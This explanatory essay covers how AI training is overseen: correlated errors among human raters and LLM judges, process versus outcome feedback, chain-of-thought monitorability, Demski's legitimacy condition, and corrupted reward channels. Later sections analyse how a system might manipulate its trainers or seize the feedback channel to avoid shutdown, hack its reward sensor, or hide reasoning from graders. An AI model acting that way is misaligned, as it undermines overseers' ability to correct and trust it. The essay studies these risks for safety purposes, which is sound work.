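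Adding raters corrects for individual slips but not for mistakes in the guidelines they all follow. Those mistakes are particularly bad for training because they are consistent, so the system can learn them. A shared AI assistant can have the same effect. If five workers choose a label because GPT-4 suggested it to all of them, they have not made five independent judgments, even if they never see each other's answers.

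### How many raters a group is worth

Statisticians express the loss as an *effective number* of raters. Let ρ be the average correlation between raters' errors. It is 0 if one rater's mistake says nothing about whether another made one, and 1 if they always err together. Then n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. A thousand would be worth just under 2, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. In the example with the guidelines, ρ is about 0.57, so three raters are worth 1.4. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that dependent sources are together worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

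The formula measures how precisely the group's average estimates an answer. It doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how accurate each rater is and which raters err together.

### Panels of model judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, but even a panel of models from different companies may not offer independent opinions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

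The average correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The nine were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

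Judges might err together because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli checked this by grouping items by how much human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes didn't help much. But people disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

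Using more accurate judges doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of responses where a trusted label identified the better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

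Some of this overlap may come from the dataset. If a trusted label is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges were already wrong much more often. A few bad labels could matter more when judges are wrong on only 8% of items.

Treating correlated votes as separate observations can also make one system look better than another when the evidence is too weak to tell. A test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons where a test that counted each item once did not.

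### Judges that share the system's mistakes

A model judge may also make the same errors as the model it is grading. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. A judge without an answer key will approve a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. It will also reject right answers to questions it gets wrong. As a result, the judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

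Two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and they would pick the same wrong answer on a third of that 4%. Chance agreement is therefore about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly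 prefer different answers still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark open-ended answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The researchers controlled for accuracy, which might raise both marks and similarity, and the correlation between the two was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

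A developer who trains a system on a judge's verdicts rewards it for the mistakes it shares with the judge. Shared mistakes also limit how much one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones and found that the larger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Differences in accuracy explained part of this pattern, but a weaker relationship remained after they controlled for accuracy.

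Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which is a problem for developers who hope that better judges will catch what people miss. The evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues also note that they haven't shown that similarity to the judge causes the higher marks. To show that, they would need a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

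The source of the shared errors is also unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of automatic judge and found that both made errors in the same places and agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper's possible explanations include shared training, overly literal reading of the grading instructions, a tendency to avoid top grades, and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. If unwritten conventions are the cause, the instructions need fixing more than the judges do.

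### Finding a shared source

Agreement rates can't show whether raters share a source. The three raters who used the misleading guidelines all agree on 73% of questions, and so would three better raters who worked independently and each had a 90% chance of being right on every question. But unanimous verdicts are right 75% of the time in the first group and 99.9% of the time in the second. If correct and wrong programs are equally common, each pattern of votes also has the same frequency in both groups, so it is impossible to tell the groups apart from the votes alone.

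Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to estimate both the judges' accuracy and the errors they share. The trusted answers need to be reached by a different route from the judges' ratings. If the people who wrote the rating guidelines also wrote the answers, the answers may contain the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and judged model against known answers, because a judge that scores one model accurately may score another too high.

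Blind labelling, in which raters commit to a verdict before they see anyone else's, prevents cascades and copying. Raters can still compare their evidence afterwards. But they may agree because they relied on the same source, so the developer should also record what each rater used, such as the version of the guidelines, the AI assistant or the system's own explanation. If nine of ten approvals rest on the same explanation and the tenth rests on the rater's own tests, the developer can treat the nine as roughly one piece of evidence and give the tenth more weight than a simple count would.

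Varying the method helps only if it changes the errors. In Hossain and colleagues' main panel, the errors of judges given the same style of prompt were no more alike than those of judges given different styles. Using judges of different ability made a bigger difference. The errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.42 for leading models from different companies. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, so a developer shouldn't give up much accuracy to get more independent judges.

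### When sharing a source does no harm

That last result also shows that people can sensibly use raters who share most of their errors. The developer just has to avoid treating three matching verdicts as three separate confirmations. Similarly, Carol can reasonably follow Ann and Bob, since this makes her more likely to be right, but anyone who counts her approval as new evidence is making a mistake.

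A shared source is also harmless if everyone can check the answer for themselves, as anyone can with the factors of 8,051.

Sometimes the developer wants raters to share a source, for example when they apply the company's own rule about which requests a chatbot should refuse. Agreement then shows that the raters understand the rule in the same way, but not that the rule is good. Asking more raters to apply it wouldn't help the developer find that out.

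## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

An AI system can also be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose someone asks a language model how many bags of seed to buy for a triangular garden with a base of 6 metres and a height of 8 metres, when each bag covers 2 square metres. The area is half of 6 × 8, or 24 square metres, so the answer is 12 bags. The model writes:

1. The area of the garden is 6 × 8 = 48 square metres.
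2. Each bag covers 2 × 2 = 4 square metres.
3. The garden needs 48 ÷ 4 = 12 bags.

Step 1 doesn't halve the triangle's area, and step 2 treats 2 square metres as a square with 2-metre sides. Each mistake doubles a number, and step 3 divides one by the other, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. This will happen with any triangular garden, as long as each bag covers 2 square metres. If each covered 3, the right answer would be 8 bags, but this method would give about 5.3.

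A reliabilist would call the answer true but unjustified, since the method fails on most other questions. *Outcome feedback* is based only on the final answer, so it rewards this solution and makes both mistakes more likely. *Process feedback* is based on the steps, so it penalizes the solution at step 1 even though the answer is right.

### The word-problem experiment

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared these two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. For outcome feedback, the researchers showed a language model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle. For process feedback, they trained the same model to imitate the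 step-by-step solutions that people had written for the dataset.

Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem and gave its most common answer. The researchers counted the wrong answers. For each model, they also had people read 200 solutions that reached the right answer and mark any faulty step.

Checking only the answers would have shown a gap of 1.2 points between the models, which were wrong 23.5% of the time with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback. But 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's right answers had a faulty step in their reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the process-trained model. If these samples are typical, the outcome-trained model got about 61% of the problems right without a faulty step, and the process-trained model about 69%.

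The step figures are rough because the readers often disagreed. Both readers found a fault in 7.9% of the outcome-trained model's correct solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. Some faults were also harmless. In an example the researchers chose because it was bad, the model correctly works out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then writes the nonsensical sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". The arithmetic before and after that sentence is correct.

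The researchers also trained reward models to choose among the 96 solutions. They trained one on labels that recorded only whether each solution's final answer was right, and another on labels from people who had marked the first major mistake in each solution.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
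| Human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on answers | The same kind of reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The reward model learned to judge steps, although it was trained on answers. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. This would explain the result in the last row of the table. The model in that row had seen only five human-written solutions and no step labels, yet its rate of faulty steps was less than half that of the model trained directly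 on final answers (12.4%). So people may not need to grade every step to produce sound reasoning, as long as the training rewards sound steps in some other way.

Sound steps also made it easier to detect when a model might be wrong. When a process-trained model could decline the 30% of questions on which its best solution scored lowest, its error rate on the questions it answered fell fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The outcome-trained model's error rate fell only threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the reward model's confidence estimates were more accurate when the steps were more reliable, though they did not test this.

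### How often faulty reasoning gets lucky

Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics probably flatters outcome feedback, because a faulty step in a mathematics problem usually leads to a wrong answer. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of a system's attempts that use sound reasoning, and suppose that sound reasoning always gives the right answer. If faulty reasoning gives the right answer with probability c, then

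share of right answers that rest on faulty reasoning = (1 − s)c / (s + (1 − s)c)

Suppose 60% of attempts use sound reasoning, which always gives the right answer. If the answer could be almost any whole number and faulty reasoning reaches it 2% of the time, only 1.3% of right answers come from faulty reasoning. If the question has two possible answers and faulty reasoning picks the right one half the time, 25% of right answers do. As evidence of sound reasoning, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of 1/c, where c is the chance that faulty reasoning gets the answer right. The ratio is 50 in the first case and 2 in the second.

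*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that recent models hardly ever reached a right answer through invalid reasoning on a standard set of mathematics problems. But when models had to choose the better of two responses and write a critique justifying the choice, they often chose correctly and wrote a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model built for such judgements.

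The mathematics result looks much better than the 11% to 20% in Uesato and colleagues' experiment, but their models were weaker, and their readers counted any faulty step, including some that did not affect the answer. The critique result is more worrying for RLHF, because developers ask model judges to choose the better of two responses. A developer who trains a judge only on whether it chose correctly will also reward many of its bad reasons.

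### Reward models for steps

In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI extended step-by-step grading to harder mathematics. They released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. They found that a model trained on such judgements to score steps, called a *process reward model*, was better at picking out correct solutions than a reward model trained on final answers.

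It is hard to say what such a model should predict. Step 3 of the garden solution divides 48 by 4 correctly, but neither number should be there. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) agrees with Lightman and colleagues that once a solution contains an error, there is no clear answer to whether a later step is correct by itself. It therefore labels the solution up to each step, which is wrong from the first error onwards, so the model's task is to find that error.

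*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some researchers use the same name for a model that instead predicts the chance that a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer. The garden example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the language model misreads the bag's coverage in only one attempt in ten. After step 1, most attempts will correctly divide 48 by 2 and get 24 bags, which is wrong.

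| Step | Outcome feedback | Is the solution correct so far? | Chance of reaching 12 from here (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The area is 48 | Rewards it | No | 10% |
| 2. A bag covers 4 | Rewards it | No | 98% |
| 3. 48 ÷ 4 = 12 | Rewards it | No | 100% |

Scoring by the chance of success penalises the first mistake but gives the second a large reward, because it makes the correct answer likely again. This score is attractive because a computer can estimate it without human labels, by finishing the solution many times and checking the results. But it still judges each step by the final answer, so it can reward faulty reasoning just as outcome feedback does. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows a related problem, in which a reward model that learned only indirectly from final answers could keep giving high scores after a fatal error.

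Another remedy is to have a language model check the labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instructs the model to judge whether a step is correct even if the reasoning after it reaches the right answer, and to look for places where a later step repairs an earlier one. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which combines outcome and process rewards, uses a model to audit solutions for guessing, skipped steps, misused theorems, and errors in logic or arithmetic.

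Process reward models still make many false approvals, which are more harmful than false rejections. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that several types often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It traces this partly to the training data. A ten-step solution that first goes wrong at step 8 provides seven "correct" labels and three "incorrect" ones, so a model can score well on the data by approving most steps.

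Human labels also remain hard to replace. In ProcessBench, a common test, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there isn't one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a method that scored 9.2% higher than a conventional process reward model trained in the same set-up. But the best overall result came from a model with much more step-by-step supervision, and a model trained on automatically generated step labels did very badly.

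Rewarding only the steps of a solution can also lead to faulty reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared different rewards for training a very small language model on mathematics, using GPT-4o to classify the model's errors. Training on process rewards alone produced long solutions whose steps looked plausible but contradicted one another, while training on outcome rewards alone produced more faulty derivations and arithmetic. Combining the two led to fewer catastrophic errors. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model and an automatic judge, but contradictions would be expected when the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are consistent.

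Methods that combine the two rewards must decide how to treat individual steps whose quality doesn't match the solution's outcome. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) rewards the correct thoughts in a successful solution and penalises the incorrect ones, so it would discourage both mistakes in the garden solution. In a failed solution, it penalises only the thoughts that led to the wrong answer, not ideas the model tried and dropped, since some of those may have been promising. The penalty for incorrect thoughts in a successful solution is weaker on problems the model solves less often.

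### Who judges the judge of reasoning

Process feedback depends on a person or model that can recognise bad reasoning, but that judge may reason badly too. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has tried to work out what a learning system would need to cope with this. He calls the aim *learning normativity*, meaning learning what one should do when no rule, example or judge defines it perfectly. His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from fluent speakers, even though those speakers make mistakes and can't state all the rules of grammar.

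In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that no feedback about what a system should do can be treated as certain. People make mistakes, some of them systematic, so a system should be able to reinterpret old feedback using what it learns later. For example, if raters mark down every unfamiliar method, the system should eventually learn to discount those marks.

Demski also argues that people need to be able to tell a system that a way of thinking is bad without first showing that it has bad results. In the garden case, the result doesn't reveal the faulty reasoning, because the answer is right. He calls this *process-level feedback*, and he thinks it should apply to the whole process, so that people can judge a thought by its "entire chain of origination". If the model treats 2 square metres as a 2-by-2 square because of a bad habit in how it learns from examples, people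 should be able to correct the habit as well as the step.

Feedback of this kind is useful only if the system generalises from it. Suppose a system gives four hypotheses about areas a probability of 25% each, and three of them contain slightly different versions of the same misconception. A person finds one of the three and removes it. Under the ordinary rules of probability, each remaining hypothesis rises to 33%, including the two that still contain the misconception. The person would have to find and remove every version.

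Demski wants a single system whose parts can all be corrected, including the ones that do the correcting. Adding a second part that learns from people's corrections to predict which hypotheses are bad would not be enough, because nothing would check that part's own hypotheses about what makes reasoning bad. A third part to oversee the second would have the same problem.

A commenter on the post thought this might not be very hard. A system could log its thoughts, and a component could read the log, judge it and make changes, occasionally to itself. Demski agreed that the problem might not take years to solve, but replied that each hypothesis would also include claims about how to evaluate hypotheses. The system's confidence in a hypothesis could then depend on its existing confidence in that same hypothesis, and it is unclear how new evidence should change such circular beliefs.

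Jérémy, an Alignment Forum contributor, reviewed Demski's original research agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman in the style of academic peer review. They doubted that language is a good example, because it has no single correct usage to learn. Journalism and fiction follow different norms, and surpassing people at grammar would not make a system's stories more compelling. They also complained that the agenda never defines "process" or "feedback" and gives no argument that its requirements are necessary for safety, though they noted that Demski later supplied such arguments.

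The review examines three ways to stop the regress and finds none satisfying:

- A system could learn to translate the feedback that people give into what they really mean. But it would learn this translation from feedback that it can't fully trust either, so this only restates the problem.
- One learner could apply a general principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, at every level. Something would still have to judge whether the learner was applying the principle well.
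- A single level could accept feedback about itself. The result would then depend heavily on the assumptions it started with, and two such systems might never reach the same conclusions.

The reviewers did not think this counted against the agenda, whose purpose was to set out open problems.

The regress is a limited obstacle to ordinary process feedback, because the judge of reasoning doesn't have to be perfect. A developer only needs some way to find the judge's mistakes that doesn't rely on its judgement. If a judge approves the garden solution, a question about bags that cover 3 square metres will reveal both the system's error and the judge's. The problem remains when nobody can test the results of the reasoning, and it is worse if the judge shares the system's misconceptions, which often happens when both are similar language models.

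### Written reasoning and actual reasoning

Demski says he was designing the system one would want if one had "magical transparency tools". Developers have something much more limited, the *chain of thought*, which is the text a reasoning model writes before it gives its answer. Researchers call this text *faithful* if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that it might not be, since most of the computation happens inside the neural network. For example, a model might have memorised the answer of 12 bags and then written the textbook steps that lead to it, and those steps would get full marks under process feedback.

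Whether a model's written steps need to match how it found its answer depends on what the steps are for. Steps that teach a pupil to find the area of a triangle serve their purpose however the model found the answer, and so does a written proof that someone can check. But an overseer may read the chain of thought to find out why a system did something, such as deleting a file. The text is then closer to a witness's account of her own reasons, and its value depends on how the model came to write it.

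A developer who rewards good reasoning steps may get better steps, but the written reasoning may also become less informative about what the model is doing, and so less useful for oversight. This is because rewarding how the reasoning looks can teach a model to leave out whatever a grader would mark down.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls overseeing systems by reading their reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Its authors include researchers at the competing companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing, for instance whether it will cause harm. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a text can leave out much of the real reasoning and still reveal the part an overseer needs. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading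 a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs.

More recent evidence suggests that this advantage will shrink. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how far they can control what they write when they do reason in text. Both abilities should make the written reasoning less useful. Models that predict text better after pretraining are also better at reasoning without writing, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. These effects can occur even if no one rewards the reasoning itself. The researchers describe both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become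 harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

OpenAI nevertheless treats grading the reasoning as a risk that developers should avoid. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a major reinforcement learning run. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This recommendation is weaker than evidence that no grader ever sees the reasoning.

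Developers have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic, one of which exposed about 8% of the chains of thought for Claude Mythos and affected two earlier models.

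OpenAI found no sign that its mistake had done harm. Giving graders access to the reasoning did not measurably change their scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also described experiments in which rewards that depended on the reasoning did not produce various changes in it. Most of these experiments used more affected samples than the training of any released model.

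Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. Its main reservation was that an influence on the graders too small to measure can still add up over a very long training run. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood roughly guessed, a grader that changed its score in only 1% of the exposed attempts would have affected up to 1.5 billion tokens. Different features of the reasoning may also change at different speeds, so an experiment that finds no change in one feature doesn't rule out a change in another.

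Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one mistake. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier models, which could pass on any faults in the earlier models' written reasoning. Rewarding a model's final output can also change its written reasoning, even if no grader sees that reasoning.

A developer could try to get the benefits of both approaches by grading the steps in the solution the model shows the user and leaving the chain of thought ungraded. The tutor's pupil would get sound steps, and the overseer would have a chain of thought that nobody had directly rewarded. The separation would be incomplete, however, because of the spillover that Redwood describes.

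### The case for judging only the answer

A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving no feedback on steps. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete way to measure success, and process feedback otherwise. Their example of a task suited to outcome feedback is computer chip layout. A program can measure a chip's area and power consumption, while a person judging each design decision would need expertise and might reject a layout that works better than any expert's.

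Even simple problems have valid solutions that look wrong. Someone could reason that two copies of the triangular garden make a rectangle of 6 × 8 = 48 square metres, which needs 24 bags, so one triangle needs 12. A hurried rater might see 48 in the first line and mark the solution wrong for forgetting to halve. Outcome feedback would correctly reward this solution, but it would also reward the faulty one.

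Evaluators probably often make errors about steps. The readers in the word-problem experiment disagreed about roughly a quarter of the outcome-trained model's correct solutions, even though these were school problems. The people who labelled steps to train the reward model had a correct solution to consult, but the researchers still discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed or the problems were ambiguous. Training a reward model on noisy step labels introduces errors that a system can exploit, and comparing a whole-number answer with an answer key avoids this problem.

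Outcome feedback also needed far less human-supplied text in the experiment, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for the written solutions. A developer could put the saved effort into more varied questions, which partly substitute for process feedback. Adding gardens of other shapes and bags of other sizes, for example, would make the faulty method fail without anyone having to read the reasoning steps. This works whenever the developer can think of a question on which the sound and faulty methods give different answers and can check those answers.

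Judging an answer by its outcome doesn't work for a plan, a legal argument or medical advice whose results will arrive too late or never. The reported outcome is then usually somebody's approval, which a system can win without doing good work. A user may also need the steps themselves, since even a correct answer about a historical event is hard to rely on without the sources behind it.

Where answers can be checked, a developer could train on the answers alone and have people read the steps in a sample of solutions only as a test. This would measure a figure like the 19.8% in the word-problem experiment without rewarding the model for pleasing the readers. The test would lose some of its value, as any held-out test would, if the developer kept adjusting the system until the readers were satisfied.

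## Feedback that the system itself can influence

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski describes an AI system that acts on feedback it predicts, before receiving it. Suppose the system correctly predicts on Tuesday that its trainers will tell it on Wednesday that it should have shut down the day before. It would shut down on Tuesday. If it instead predicted the message "shut down now", it would use Tuesday to prepare and shut down on Wednesday when the order came. Demski compares the system to a time-travel device that lets people send messages to their earlier selves.

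A known problem with machines that learn what people want is that they may ignore people once they can predict what people would say. Demski's system would avoid this problem because it obeys the correction it predicts. But a system that can predict a verdict can often change it too. The trainers might say "you were right to keep running" on Wednesday because they had inspected the system and found nothing wrong, or because it had spent Tuesday persuading them.

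### Trusting a later opinion

Demski calls the attitude behind the Tuesday shutdown *endorsement*. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim X if, supposing that Bob gives X a probability of p, she would give it the same probability:

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p

Alice can endorse Bob's opinion without knowing what it is, as people do when they decide to go by a weather forecast they haven't seen yet. She can also endorse him on some subjects and not others. The same idea applies to values if Alice would adopt Bob's estimate of how good an option is.

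The *reflection principle*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed, requires people to endorse their own future opinions:

P_today(X | P_tomorrow(X) = p) = p

It follows that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is:

P_today(X) = E_today[P_tomorrow(X)]

Suppose the system thinks Wednesday's feedback is equally likely to leave it 90% or 70% sure that it should have shut down on Tuesday. By this rule it should already be 80% sure. Since the trainers' feedback shapes what the system will believe on Wednesday, trusting its future beliefs means accepting their feedback in advance.

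The principle is unrealistic for people. Demski wouldn't defer to himself a year from now about what he ate yesterday, because by then he will have forgotten. People also shouldn't defer to the opinions they will hold when drunk, exhausted or dreaming. A man who plans to drink tonight may know that by midnight he will feel sure he can drive home, but he should still book a taxi. He could rely on the same feeling if he planned to drink only water.

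### Why full trust rewards manipulation

A system that endorses all its future beliefs values each plan, a, at whatever it expects to think of that plan later:

V_today(a) = E_today[V_tomorrow(a) | the system does a]

Suppose the system predicts that its trainers will teach it that shutting down was worth 0.8. It could also keep running and spend the day persuading them that this was right. It estimates that persuasion has a 95% chance of succeeding and that it would receive a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected value is 0.95. The system therefore chooses persuasion, because 0.95 is higher than 0.8 and the formula doesn't account for how the trainers came to approve.

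Seizing the feedback channel looks even better to the system, since it could then give itself feedback that doing so was correct. Demski concludes that this system isn't *corrigible* (open to correction) in any practical sense, although it accepts every correction it receives. He also doubts that a system built to search for the reasoning people would most readily endorse would help, because the top-scoring candidate would probably exploit a flaw in how people judge what to trust.

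His remedy is for the system to trust its future beliefs only as far as it judges the feedback behind them to be legitimate. In the simplest version, the reflection principle gains a condition:

P_today(X | P_tomorrow(X) = p, and legitimate feedback produced that belief) = p

Feedback is not legitimate if the system got it by manipulating people or taking over the feedback channel. When the system considers persuading its trainers, it can still predict their approval, but it no longer treats that approval as a reason to think the plan is good, so it has to rely on what it already believes. If earlier training has taught it that continuing to run when its trainers would probably want it to stop is worth 0.2, it will shut down.

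But if earlier training had left that value at 0.9, the new condition would not stop it. Discounting the approval removes a reason to manipulate people without supplying a reason not to. Demski expects trainers to supply one by giving feedback against manipulation and against the general idea that whatever people will reward is good.

The condition also gives the system grounds for ignoring people. Demski says the system wouldn't resist a shutdown unless there were real signs of illegitimacy, but it would judge those signs itself. If it wrongly decided that someone had deceived its trainers, it might disregard an order the trainers had good reason to give. A developer would have to weigh this error against the opposite one, in which the system accepts approval it has manufactured.

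### Marks of legitimacy

Demski lists several dozen features that might make reasoning more legitimate. Some belong to the argument itself, such as valid logic and a few simple assumptions. Many concern how people reached the conclusion, such as having no agenda or arguing both sides as well as they could. Several independent lines of reasoning might also agree, or the method might have very rarely failed in cases that someone could check. For group decisions, he includes fair trials, democratic votes and a chance for those affected to object.

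If a system learned to produce these marks, some would remain more reliable than others. As with persuasion, a developer can ask whether each mark would also be present if the conclusion were false. A method's record on questions with known answers is much harder to fake than an explanation that many people find convincing.

Demski suspects that no short definition covers legitimacy, and he wants people and AI systems to improve their understanding of it together. Their initial understanding must be good enough for later work to reduce its errors rather than multiply them. He admits that legitimacy is fragile in places, because an account that ruled out most ways of manipulating people but missed a few could still lead to catastrophe.

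A commenter on the post also raised the problem that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy. One person may consider an emotional appeal fair, while another considers it manipulation. Systems that started from these two views could reach outcomes that the other person would find unacceptable, even if neither system made a mistake by its own standards. The commenter advised taking steps that seem legitimate by present standards and not demanding guarantees. This is a serious problem for a long process of refinement. It matters less for everyday oversight, because people who disagree about emotional appeals can still agree that a verdict doesn't count if the system wrote it.

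### Beliefs, goals and present values

Another critic of Demski's approach objected that corrigibility is about what a system wants, whereas his proposal changes what the system believes. Developers normally train a system's beliefs to predict the world accurately. If they also edit in a false belief, for instance about how biological weapons work, the prediction training will keep working against the edit and may circumvent it. Goals don't have this problem, because accurate prediction doesn't favour one goal over another. The critic would therefore correct the goals and leave beliefs alone.

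Demski replied that beliefs and goals are hard to separate. A user could ask a powerful predictor what he will do next, given that he will soon own a superweapon, and the answer would be a plan for getting one. Predictions also affect the world when people act on them. If a robot does whatever its predictor expects, either "it will stand up" or "it will stay seated" would come true if predicted, so training for accuracy doesn't favor one over the other. Demski thinks that a widely trusted predictor could unintentionally make harmful self-fulfilling prophecies this way, so people need to give feedback on how it uses its predictions as well as on whether they come true. The critic agreed that there must be some way to select between such predictions, but wanted the selection to be based on goals.

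The objection is strongest against trainers who teach falsehoods, a practice Demski himself considers illegitimate. But "You should have shut down on Tuesday" is a judgement about what was best, and no amount of accurate prediction would contradict it.

The critic also asked whether a simpler design would do. An *observation-utility* agent predicts what a plan would lead to and scores the result by its current values, ignoring any score it might receive later. It gains nothing by persuading its trainers to change their opinion, because their later opinion doesn't affect its calculation. For the same reason, it ignores honest changes of opinion. If its current values favour continuing to run, Wednesday's verdict gives it no reason to shut down on Tuesday, and it may have an incentive to prevent the trainers from changing those values. The design removes the incentive to corrupt later feedback,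 but it also loses the benefit of that feedback unless the agent's values already include doing what people would later advise.

### A reward that misreports

Two groups of researchers have looked for training methods that remove the incentive to manipulate feedback without requiring the system to know what manipulation is. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separate the true reward of a situation, s, from the reward the system observes:

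observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

C_s is whatever happens to the reward signal in situation s. Usually it leaves the signal unchanged. But in one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading of 1. This false reading is the same on every visit, unlike random noise.

No method can solve this problem without some assumption about what can go wrong. For any world that fits the robot's observations, there is a mirror-image world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption differs so that the readings stay the same. In one world the shower's reading is false and baking cakes is worthwhile, while in the other the cakes' reading is false and the robot should stand in the shower. The robot can't tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same way in both, and behavior that earns a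 high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that, as a result, every robot's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible robot.

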